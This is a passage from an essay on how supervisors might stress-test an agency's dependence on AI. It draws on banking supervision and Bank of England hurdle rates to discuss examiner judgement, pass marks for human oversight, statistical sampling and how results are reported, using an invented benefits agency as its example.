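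The right to appeal usually belongs to the institution under examination, which has no reason to challenge a rating that is too generous. If every successful appeal makes a rating more lenient, the average rating will gradually become more lenient too. In the school places example, both parents and the city should be able to appeal.

### No outcome to check against

Weather forecasters can find out how good their judgement is. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. An examiner who writes that voters have suffered a "serious" loss of political agency will never get such feedback, because no later event settles whether "serious" was right.

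Supervisors' judgement is hard to check even in banking, where failures are easy to see. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) find that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. But they also find that failures typically result from supervisors' own decisions to close banks. Supervisors base these decisions on the banks' accounts, which they have partly shaped by making troubled banks recognise losses. Supervisors are therefore partly predicting what their own agencies will do.

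A correct warning can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. If an examiner warns that a city could no longer allocate school places without AI, and the city responds by rehiring two officials, the next outage may go smoothly and make the warning look exaggerated.

An agency that supervises AI can measure how much its examiners disagree without knowing the right answer. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases separately. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The agency could give five examiners the same file on an invented hospital. If their ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the agency shouldn't be publishing ratings by a single examiner. If all five give a 2, they are consistent, though they may all be making the same mistake.

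The agency can also test whether examiners find the relevant facts. It might write a contract for an invented city, hide in it a clause that forbids changes to the AI's criteria for ten years, and count how many examiners notice the clause. This works like the seeded-error test for clerks. It doesn't show whether the examiners who found the clause gave it the right importance.

### What examiners notice and what influences them

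An examiner on site can find out why a score is high or low. Clerks at two insurers might both catch 60% of planted errors, at one because they are poorly trained and at the other because their manager shouts at anyone who slows down the queue. The examiner may also find something that nobody thought to measure, such as an AI supplier writing the training course for the officials meant to supervise it. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a presentation on recent banking research, reports that examiners add information that isn't public, and that their ratings are more informative when they work on site and close to the bank.

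Relying on judgement makes ratings harder to compare, however, particularly over time. About 80% of American banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed in the Federal Reserve's latest supervision report, a sharp increase from 2024, according to Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. Because the Federal Reserve had revised its review system, the increase alone doesn't show how much the banks improved. *Supervision Matters* also notes that the tone of supervision changes over the economic cycle. An agency that changes its criteria could have examiners rate a sample of old files again under the new ones, to separate the effect of the new criteria from real improvement.

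Judgements are also harder to contest than measurements. A hospital can recount how many scans its radiologists read correctly, but it has no similar way to refute the judgement that "the culture discourages questions". An examiner can make a judgement easier to contest by giving the evidence for it, for example that 7 of 12 nurses had kept quiet about an error in the past year.

Pressure is a more serious problem, because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. The state examiners in *Inconsistent Regulators* apparently went easier on banks because they cared about the local economy. Someone examining a town whose largest employer sells the AI system might do the same. When the harm is to political agency, an examiner may even work for the government whose accountability she is assessing. A panel from outside that government would help, as would fixed terms for examiners. The supervisor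 should also rotate examiners from the start, since researchers only discovered how lenient the state examiners were because the law made them alternate with federal ones.

### Supervisors who rely on AI

Examiners have a lot to read, and AI can help. The European Central Bank's supervisors already have a tool called Athena for searching and analysing their documents. AI can also be better than examiners at some predictions. The current version of *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine-learning models beat CAMELS ratings at narrow forecasting tasks, although the models couldn't reproduce the examiners' assessments.

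A model can't learn to make such forecasts for political agency or epistemic autonomy, because there are no outcomes to train it on. A developer would probably train it on past examiners' ratings instead. If those examiners were lenient in towns with high unemployment, the model could reproduce that leniency.

Using one AI system throughout an agency could make the agency's ratings look more reliable than they are. If five examiners all start from the same AI summary of a contract, they may all miss the same clause and all give the city a 2. A test of how often they disagree would then show high agreement despite the shared mistake. If three examiners each make independent errors in 20% of cases, the majority is wrong in about 10%, but if all three follow a summary that misleads them in 20% of cases, the majority is wrong in 20%. The institution being rated may also have used the same model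 to write the documents that the agency's model summarises.

Examiners can also lose their skills. Their judgement is valuable largely because they notice things that aren't in the accounts, and they may get worse at this if they stop reading files and interviewing staff. The agency should therefore test its examiners too. It could have them record a first rating before they see the AI's suggestion and carry out perhaps one examination in ten without AI. It could also plant errors in some of the AI's summaries.

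## Setting a pass mark and reporting the result: one test worked through

Somebody has to decide how low a retention ratio or an examiner's rating can be before it counts as a fail. Regulators also choose the hurdle rate for banks, although it appears objective, and the Bank of England has changed its choice several times.

### How the Bank of England moved its hurdle

In 2014 the Bank of England held every bank to the same CET1 ratio of 4.5%. A bank that fell below it would normally have to strengthen its capital, according to the Bank's *Key elements of the 2014 stress test* (2014). A bank that stayed above it might also have to, for instance if the test had missed one of the bank's major risks.

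In 2018, the Bank of England raised the standard for banks whose failure would do the most damage to the economy. These banks hold extra capital called systemic buffers, and *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2018) included all of these buffers in their hurdle rates. In earlier tests, a large bank that met its minimum but missed a higher standard could face milder action.

A new accounting rule also took effect that year, requiring banks to record expected loan losses sooner. The rule would not increase banks' losses in a recession, but it would make their capital ratios fall faster at the start. The Bank lowered its hurdle rates to compensate. In 2025 it stopped doing this, changed parts of the scenario instead, and compared banks only with their minimum requirements.

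| Standard | Required ratio, all banks combined | Lowest ratio in the test | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 test: minimum plus systemic buffers, lowered for the accounting rule | 6.9% | 10.8% | 3.8 points |
| 2025 test: minimum only | 6.2% | 11.0% | 4.8 points |
| 2025 test, if the Bank had used the minimum plus systemic buffers | 7.8% | 11.0% | 3.2 points |

The first row comes from the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2023), and its margin reflects unrounded figures. The other two rows use the Bank's results from December 2025.

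The consultancy Deloitte compared the first two rows and concluded that the Bank had in effect lowered the pass mark. Deloitte's *The Stress Test That Lost Its Bite* (2025) also argues that the Bank has locked in a milder test for the future. The third row shows that the banks had less room above the minimum plus systemic buffers in 2025 than in 2022/23. All seven still passed against that standard, so the lower hurdle didn't change any bank's result. Deloitte's argument about the future is stronger for the scenario than for the pass mark, because the Bank intends to keep its changes to the scenario but expects to return to the minimum plus systemic buffers.

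The choice of standard still matters. The Bank calculated that the seven banks had about £60 billion more than the 7.8% standard required, so each percentage point is worth roughly £19 billion and the gap between 6.2% and 7.8% is about £30 billion. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) explained before the test that a bank could fall into this gap without having to add capital.

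In setting these numbers, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee weighs the higher borrowing costs that come with more capital against the financial crises that the capital prevents. In December 2025 the committee cut its benchmark for the whole system from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, using a slightly broader measure of capital than CET1. It judged 13% to be towards the lower end of the range that would probably be best for long-run growth. Even with every cost and benefit measured in pounds, the analysis produced a range, and the committee chose a point within it.

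The Bank sometimes adjusts a hurdle to get the result it wants. In July 2026 it proposed changes to a second requirement, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, regardless of risk. One buffer would rise from 35% to 50% of its risk-weighted equivalent. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), the stress test would probably count only 40%, so that banks wouldn't need more capital to pass.

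A supervisor who sets a pass mark for human oversight is therefore doing what bank regulators also do. But she lacks the evidence they have, because nobody has estimated what an extra percentage point of oversight costs or how much harm it prevents. She can still give her reasons for the mark and, when she changes it, publish the latest result against both the old mark and the new one.

### A floor from past performance

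In this section, a floor is the minimum acceptable result for one type of loss, and a good result on another type can't make up for falling below it. The simplest floor is a share of what people could do before.

In this invented example, a benefits agency receives 1,500 claims a week. Before it used AI, each caseworker could correctly decide 25 claims a week. A supervisor could require caseworkers to keep at least 75% of that ability, or 18.75 claims a week each.

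A pass mark based on past performance is easy to check if somebody recorded the earlier result, but that result may be a poor standard. If the agency's reviewers only ever caught half of all errors, keeping 90% of that ability would mean catching 45%, which would give claimants little protection.

The floor can also fall over time if the supervisor compares each year's result with the previous year's. If the supervisor allows a 5% drop each time, the agency could pass ten tests in a row and end up with 60% of its original ability (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). AI developers face a similar problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how many of them judge a new model by its "marginal risk", the difference from a baseline they choose. Raman and colleagues, who propose thresholds for intolerable AI risks, warn that if existing models serve as the baseline, the total risk could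 grow exponentially as each new model adds a little more. The supervisor can keep the floor from falling by comparing every result with a baseline from one fixed date.

### A floor from what recovery would take

A supervisor can instead start from what the agency would have to do if it lost the AI. Its 80 caseworkers now mostly review the AI's decisions. To keep up with 1,500 claims a week on their own, they would each have to decide 1,500 ÷ 80 = 18.75 claims a week. That happens to be 75% of the old figure, which gives a reason for the floor of 0.75. If the caseworkers fell below it, unanswered claims would pile up.

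The same approach works for the number of people who still know the job. Caseworkers at the agency can currently decide 20 claims a week without AI, so it needs 75 of them. If each experienced caseworker can train four new ones in six months, 15 experienced caseworkers are enough to rebuild the whole team (15 + 60 = 75). If the agency had only three months, and each could train just one person in that time, it would need 38. The floor therefore depends on how long claimants can wait. (This leaves out resignations and the claims that would go unanswered during the training.)

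Moon and Boudreaux propose a similar floor for collective decisions, a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions (the groups that can settle a decision). They suggest it for areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure, and think the minimum should reflect what each area needs to keep its decisions legitimate and reversible.

The wording of such a minimum can change the result. In the committee of five people and two AI systems from earlier, any four votes carry a decision. The committee meets a rule that every minimal coalition must include a person, because the AI systems have only two votes. But it fails a rule that people must form a majority of every minimal coalition, because 10 of the 35 minimal coalitions consist of two people and both AI systems.

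Moon and Boudreaux also point out that, to restore human control, an organisation has to preserve its institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating as well as having skilled staff. For the benefits agency, that might include records of the reasons behind the eligibility rules and a committee that still meets to discuss them.

### Floors from the law and the public

Some legal duties already include a number. American states, for example, generally have 30 days to process an application for food stamps. A supervisor could use a deadline like this to work out how many applications staff must be able to handle without AI. Other duties don't include one. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions, but it doesn't set the share of errors that the human has to catch, so an official who signs everything might still comply with its wording.

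A legal floor has the advantage that claimants can enforce it in court. But a legislature that wrote a deadline decades ago was probably worried about slow offices, and a very fast AI system that nobody checks would easily meet the deadline.

Where the law is silent, a supervisor can ask the public. Suppose the agency's AI gets 4% of claims wrong, or 60 a week. A panel of residents could hear from claimants and caseworkers, then choose between these options:

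| Share of errors that reviewers must catch | Wrong decisions that reach claimants each week |
|---|---|
| 60% | 24 |
| 70% | 18 |
| 85% | 9 |

The panel should also see how much staff time careful review would take under each option. If it chooses 70%, the supervisor has a minimum with a public justification. The options offered can still influence the panel's choice, so its members should be able to propose their own.

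The supervisor also has to decide whether the pass mark is catching at least 70% of errors or letting through at most 18 wrong decisions a week. If a new version of the AI makes half as many errors, reviewers could catch only 40% of them and still let through just 18 a week. That would be fine for claimants as long as the AI works as expected. I would keep the 70%, because oversight is partly meant to catch failures that nobody expected.

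AI developers have mostly set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it decided which risks to tolerate, because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what they would accept. In a survey of AI experts cited by Raman and colleagues, between 51% and 78% wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

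### What published AI thresholds can offer

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit certain risks outright instead of trying to manage them.

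A supervisor can't copy the AI thresholds, because they mostly describe what a model can do. Raman and colleagues list "loss of human oversight" as a risk, but the thresholds they propose for it include whether a model can copy itself or substantially speed up AI research. The benefits agency's system could fall far short of both thresholds while its reviewers approve everything they see. There is also no agreed method to borrow. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risks, even for catastrophic misuse, the focus of their paper.

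Two of the principles in Raman and colleagues' proposal do apply here. One is that different evaluators with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. The criterion "Reviewers must catch 70% of planted errors" comes much closer to meeting this principle than "Reviewers must remain vigilant".

The other is a margin of safety, which the supervisor can base on how fast the ability declines. If catch rates at similar agencies fall by 5 percentage points a year and the supervisor tests every two years, an agency could lose 10 points between tests. If she considers anything below 60% unacceptable, she should set the floor at 70%.

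### The agency takes its decisions back

Over five years, the agency raises the share of claims its AI decides from 10% to 90%, while caseworkers review the results. The stress test is meant to show what would happen if a court then ordered the agency to take all these decisions back within a month.

The supervisor plants 400 errors among the AI's decisions over several months, and the caseworkers catch 240, down from 340 of 400 in the first year. She also has them decide claims without the AI, and they average 20 correct decisions a week instead of 25.

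A panel of experts then labels each of the four losses from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). Oversight gets a D and skills get a B. Epistemic autonomy gets a C, because caseworkers rarely look beyond the AI's summary of a claimant's circumstances. Political agency gets a B, because a new minister could change the eligibility criteria but would need the supplier's help. Finally, an examiner spends a week at the agency and rates it "satisfactory".

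| Method | Result | Floor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 60%, down from 85% | 70% | Fail |
| Retention ratio for skills | 0.80 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Total, each label worth three times the last | 42 of 324 (13%) | None | None |
| Total, labels worth 1 to 5 | 11 of 20 (55%) | None | None |
| Examiner's rating | Satisfactory | None | Pass |

With the factor of three, the total is 27 + 3 + 9 + 3 = 42 out of 324 (four Es). With equal steps, it is 4 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 11 out of 20. The agency fails on floors because it has to clear both and does not.

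### How one agency can get all these results

The two totals use the same labels and differ only in the value function. An official who wanted to reassure the public could truthfully report that the agency suffered 13% of the maximum harm, and a critic could truthfully report 55%. If the labels ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the equal steps would give 7 out of 16, or 44%. Under a 50% limit, the agency would therefore fail on one of these scales and pass on the other two. None of the percentages is a share of anything outside the scoring system.

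A total also lets improvements in some areas offset a failure in another. Suppose the agency retrains its staff to decide claims by hand and renegotiates its contract so that the minister can change the criteria freely. Skills and political agency both improve from B to A, and the equal-step total falls from 11 to 9, a score of 45%, which is under the 50% limit. But if the agency's reviewers still catch only 60% of the AI's errors, as many wrong decisions reach claimants as before.

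A floor prevents this, which is why I would use floors for the verdict. But floors have drawbacks. An agency that catches 69% of errors and does very well on everything else fails, while one that barely clears every floor passes. Each added floor also gives an agency another chance to fail through bad luck. If an agency deserves to pass four floors and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing each, it has a 34% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9⁴). Expert labels can still help decide which failing agency needs attention first.

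The examiner's "satisfactory" may also be correct. She found that managers knew which claims the AI decided, answered complaints quickly and had a written plan for taking over. An agency can do all that while its reviewers miss 40% of planted errors. But she may have been lenient, and a second examiner who hadn't seen her rating would help to check that.

Her rating shouldn't cancel the failed floor. The Bank of England's 2014 rules are a good model because they used judgement to decide what a bank had to do after its result. Supervisors could demand action from a bank that cleared the hurdle, and they could decide that a bank below it needed no further measures if it was already doing enough. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2016) reports that the Royal Bank of Scotland missed its hurdle that year and had already updated its plan to strengthen its capital by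 the time the results came out. Likewise, the benefits agency would keep its fail, and the examiner would judge whether its plan to improve was good enough.

### When the sample is too small

One of the agency's regional offices runs its own test with 40 planted errors. Its reviewers catch 30, or 75%, and the manager announces that the office has cleared the 70% floor.

But a different set of 40 errors might have given a different result. A standard calculation (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% range of roughly 60% to 86% for the office's true catch rate. The range includes rates well below the floor and well above it, so the test doesn't show whether the office passes.

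The 400 errors in the main test give a much narrower range, about 55% to 65%. The whole range is below 70%, so the agency's failure is unlikely to be bad luck.

When a range overlaps a threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample. For a result of 75% to clear a 70% floor, the office would need about 320 planted errors, or 8,000 decisions at 20 errors in every 500. With that sample, an office with a true rate of exactly 75% would still score below 75%, and so miss a clear pass, about half the time. To have an 80% chance of a clear pass, it would need about 640 errors. A small office may never process enough claims, so the supervisor could instead combine results from several offices or years.

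These ranges only account for chance in the sample. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, even 4,000 of them will give a precise catch rate that is too high for real errors. The ranges are also calculated as if each error were independent of the others. If 10 reviewers see 40 errors each and two of them have stopped reading the files, the errors those two miss aren't independent, and the true range is wider.

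### Which mistake is worse

A supervisor who can't get a larger sample has to choose between risking a false pass, which leaves a real loss in place, and risking a false fail, which forces an agency to fix something that was good enough. The table shows how often each would happen in a test with 40 planted errors if the real floor is 70%.

| Errors an office must catch to pass | Chance that an office with a true rate of 65% passes | Chance that an office with a true rate of 75% fails |
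|---|---|---|
| 28 of 40 (70%) | 31% | 18% |
| 32 of 40 (80%) | 3% | 70% |

Raising the mark to 32 nearly eliminates the false passes, but it fails most of the offices that should narrowly pass.

The lower mark is probably fine if the loss is easy to reverse, because an office that wrongly passes will be tested again and its reviewers can retrain. It is harder to justify if the last people who know the job are about to retire. Once fewer than 15 experienced caseworkers remain, the agency can no longer rebuild its team within six months, and once none remain, it may not be able to rebuild it at all.

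The supervisor can make this reasoning explicit. For the office that caught 30 of 40, if she had no other information about it, there would be about a 27% chance that its true rate is below 70%. She should then fail it if

0.27 × harm of a false pass > 0.73 × harm of a false fail

which is true if a false pass is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false fail. This brings back part of the problem of a common unit, because she has to compare two different harms. But she doesn't need a price for either. She only has to judge whether one is more than 2.7 times as bad as the other, and when the loss might be permanent that may be an easy judgement to make.

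A simpler rule has much the same effect. For reversible losses, the agency passes if its measured result is above the floor, but for losses that may be irreversible, the whole range must be above it, so the agency must show that it still has the ability. Raman and colleagues describe a similar choice for developers, who can compare a risk threshold with either their average estimate or the worse end of its range.

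Irreversibility doesn't justify failing everyone, though. A false fail can also do permanent damage, for instance if the agency goes back to slower manual decisions and a claimant loses their home while waiting for a payment. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. That rule is too strict for a catch rate of 69%, but it makes more sense for the ability to recover at all.

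A third verdict, "undecided", would often be better than a forced choice. While the supervisor collects more data, the agency could keep using the AI for the claims it already decides without handing over any more, and delay the departure of experienced staff. These steps cost relatively little and are easy to undo.

### What to publish

Suppose the supervisor had five experts on her panel. This is how she might report the invented agency's result:

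| Loss | Result and range | Floor and reason | Verdict | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Reviewers caught 60% of planted errors (55% to 65%), down from 85%. Label D (C to D) | 70%, which a residents' panel chose to limit wrong decisions to 18 a week | Fail | One expert would accept 60% because the AI now makes fewer errors |
| Skills | Retention ratio 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84). Label B (A to C) | 0.75, the least that lets staff keep up with new claims | Pass | One expert thinks the test included too few unusual claims |
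| Epistemic autonomy | Label C (A to D) | None, because no reliable test exists | No verdict | Two experts gave a B |
| Political agency | Label B (A to D) | A new minister must be able to change the criteria within 12 months | Undecided | One expert doubts that the supplier would cooperate |

The agency fails overall because it missed the floor for oversight. The report should give the examiner's "satisfactory" and her reasons below that result, along with the date of the baseline and any floor that has changed since the last test. I would leave out the totals. If a minister insists on one, the supervisor should publish both, because readers who see 13% next to 55% are less likely to rely on either.

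The dissent column matters most where the evidence is weakest. A reader who sees only "epistemic autonomy: C" can't tell whether five experts agreed on the grade or compromised on it. The supervisor can also use dissent to improve the next year's test, for example by including more unusual claims if an expert thinks the drill had too few.

Some readers will remember only "fail", as happens with bank stress tests, but a profile at least lets a journalist or a claimant find out what failed.

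### How much to restore

A bank that misses its hurdle knows how much capital to add, but the benefits agency knows only that it is 10 percentage points short on oversight, which means its reviewers should catch 6 more errors each week.

The agency could have a second person review every decision. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²), which is more than the agency needs. But if the second reviewer tends to overlook the same errors and finds only a fifth of those the first missed, the total is 68%, and the agency fails again after doubling its review costs. Retraining might work better if reviewers don't recognise the errors, or a lower caseload if they don't have time to look for them.

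The agency could test each remedy on a different group of caseworkers and then plant errors again. To reliably detect a rise from 60% to 70%, it would need about 360 planted errors in each group. This would be slow and fairly expensive. The results also may not apply to another agency, whereas a pound of capital adds the same amount to any bank's CET1.

The floor also doesn't determine how much an agency should improve. Reaching 70% would be enough to pass, but reviewers used to catch 85%, and an agency that stops at exactly 70% could fall below the floor again within a year.

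Floors that describe a task come closest to showing what remedy is needed. If the retention ratio for skills had been 0.70, each caseworker could decide 17.5 claims a week, and all 80 together could decide 1,400. The agency would be 100 claims short and would need six more caseworkers working at the same rate. If it had 11 experienced caseworkers and needed 15 to rebuild its team within six months, it would have to find four more. A supervisor who can choose between floors should therefore prefer one stated in people, claims or weeks.

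This is rarely possible for political agency, because two problems that need different remedies could get the same label. If a new minister can't change the eligibility criteria because the supplier's contract forbids it, the government has to renegotiate the contract. If the minister can change them but no longer has anyone who understands what they do, the government has to hire people who can work that out.
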